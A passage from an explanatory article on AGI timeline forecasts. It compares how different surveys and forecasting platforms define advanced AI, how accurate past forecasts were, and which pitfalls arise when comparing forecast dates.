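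The estimate has two weaknesses. It comes mostly from people who think that advanced AI will speed up robotics, and someone who shares Lee's doubts would add more time. It also depends on how much physical work the definition requires. No forecaster in the table gave one date for all cognitive jobs and another for all jobs, which would be the most useful comparison. LEAP could get that comparison by asking its panel about the same definition without the word "non-physical".

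### Whose forecasts have held up

If forecasts depend more on who makes them than on the definition, the forecasters' track records matter. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so the only evidence comes from shorter-term forecasts.

Most of these forecasts were too cautious. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years. Todd had also expected slower progress.

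LEAP's experts are among those who expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their median forecast for the best score on a hard programming test was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the questions, though later sets may be harder. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These famous mathematics problems, which include the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize.

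The researchers in AI Impacts' survey did worse on this question. They expected AI to solve a problem of this kind only after HLMI, which means after 2047. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they had also thought that AI wouldn't write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could do so within a year or two.

More effort doesn't seem to solve the problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first surveys, whereas AI Impacts' survey took about 16 minutes. Even people who forecast AI for a living were surprised in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI had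 caused most of the speed-up. Kokotajlo's model, which predicted the fastest progress of any in the group, had put the chance of such a large effect by then at less than 4 per cent. METR's estimate is the main reason all the group's forecasters now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

These records favour the earlier dates for cognitive work, but less strongly than they may seem to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. A forecaster can be right about next year's test scores and still be wrong about how far an AI with high scores is from replacing a lawyer.

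The record also contains little evidence about robots, because nearly all of these forecasts were about software. The little there is suggests that people have overestimated robots. Between 2016 and 2023, AI Impacts' respondents moved their dates for replacing AI researchers earlier, but their dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later. If people continue to underestimate software and overestimate robots, AI will meet cognitive-only definitions sooner than expected, and the wait for physical work will be longer than the two or three years above. Metaculus's forecasters evidently expect a shorter wait, since they cut the gap almost in half within a year.

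### What to check before comparing two dates

A comparison of forecasts should start from the original wording of each definition, because summaries often change it. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply, and it would make the 69-year gap look unsurprising. 80,000 Hours writes "better or more cheaply", a standard that a machine could meet by doing everything badly but at a low price. Originals can also be inconsistent. LEAP's announcement sets the standard at the 90th percentile in the main text, but a footnote refers to "the top human performance".

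Forecasts can depend on how much physical work a definition includes. Metaculus requires only that an AI assemble a model car, whereas FAOL requires that AI be able to do every manual job. Calling both definitions "physical-inclusive" hides a difference that could shift forecasts by decades. Vague wording can also leave it unclear whether physical work counts at all. Lifland and colleagues describe the same AI as able to do all white-collar work and as better than top experts at "virtually all tasks", but only the first description clearly excludes physical work such as plumbing.

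The event that settles the question can be as important as the definition. HLMI counts once it is feasible, even if nobody uses it. Metaculus's system has to be publicly announced, and LEAP's has to be on sale. LEAP's forecasters also predicted whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than whether it would exist. Panelists who define AGI strictly could delay that agreement for years after the technology arrived.

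*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out an error in how the institute reported an earlier LEAP question. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was sure that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would think there was no chance of a majority for it. The question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority.

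Headlines leave out the conditions on these forecasts. LEAP's forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century, the AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and the 2047 forecast for HLMI assumes that science continues without a major disruption. Removing any of these conditions would make the forecast date later.

The date of a forecast also matters, as does whether a chart mixes several definitions. AI Impacts' forecasts are from 2023, before any of the systems that people now argue about existed. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* shows how well-known researchers' forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026, and finds that everyone who updated in early 2026 moved to an earlier date. It puts all the forecasts under one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive work, but describes this as "a bit of a stretch" for some. The direction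 in which a person's forecast moves is still informative if they kept the same definition, but a two-year gap between two people on the chart may not reflect a real disagreement.

A median doesn't show how unsure forecasters are. Grace herself writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the survey's forecasts are "highly reliable". Metaculus gives a range of 2028 to 2036 for general AI, while LEAP's experts put the middle half of their probability between 2039 and 2065. These ranges don't overlap, so uncertainty about the date is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the two groups disagree widely about how fast AI is advancing, or they are using the same name for different events.
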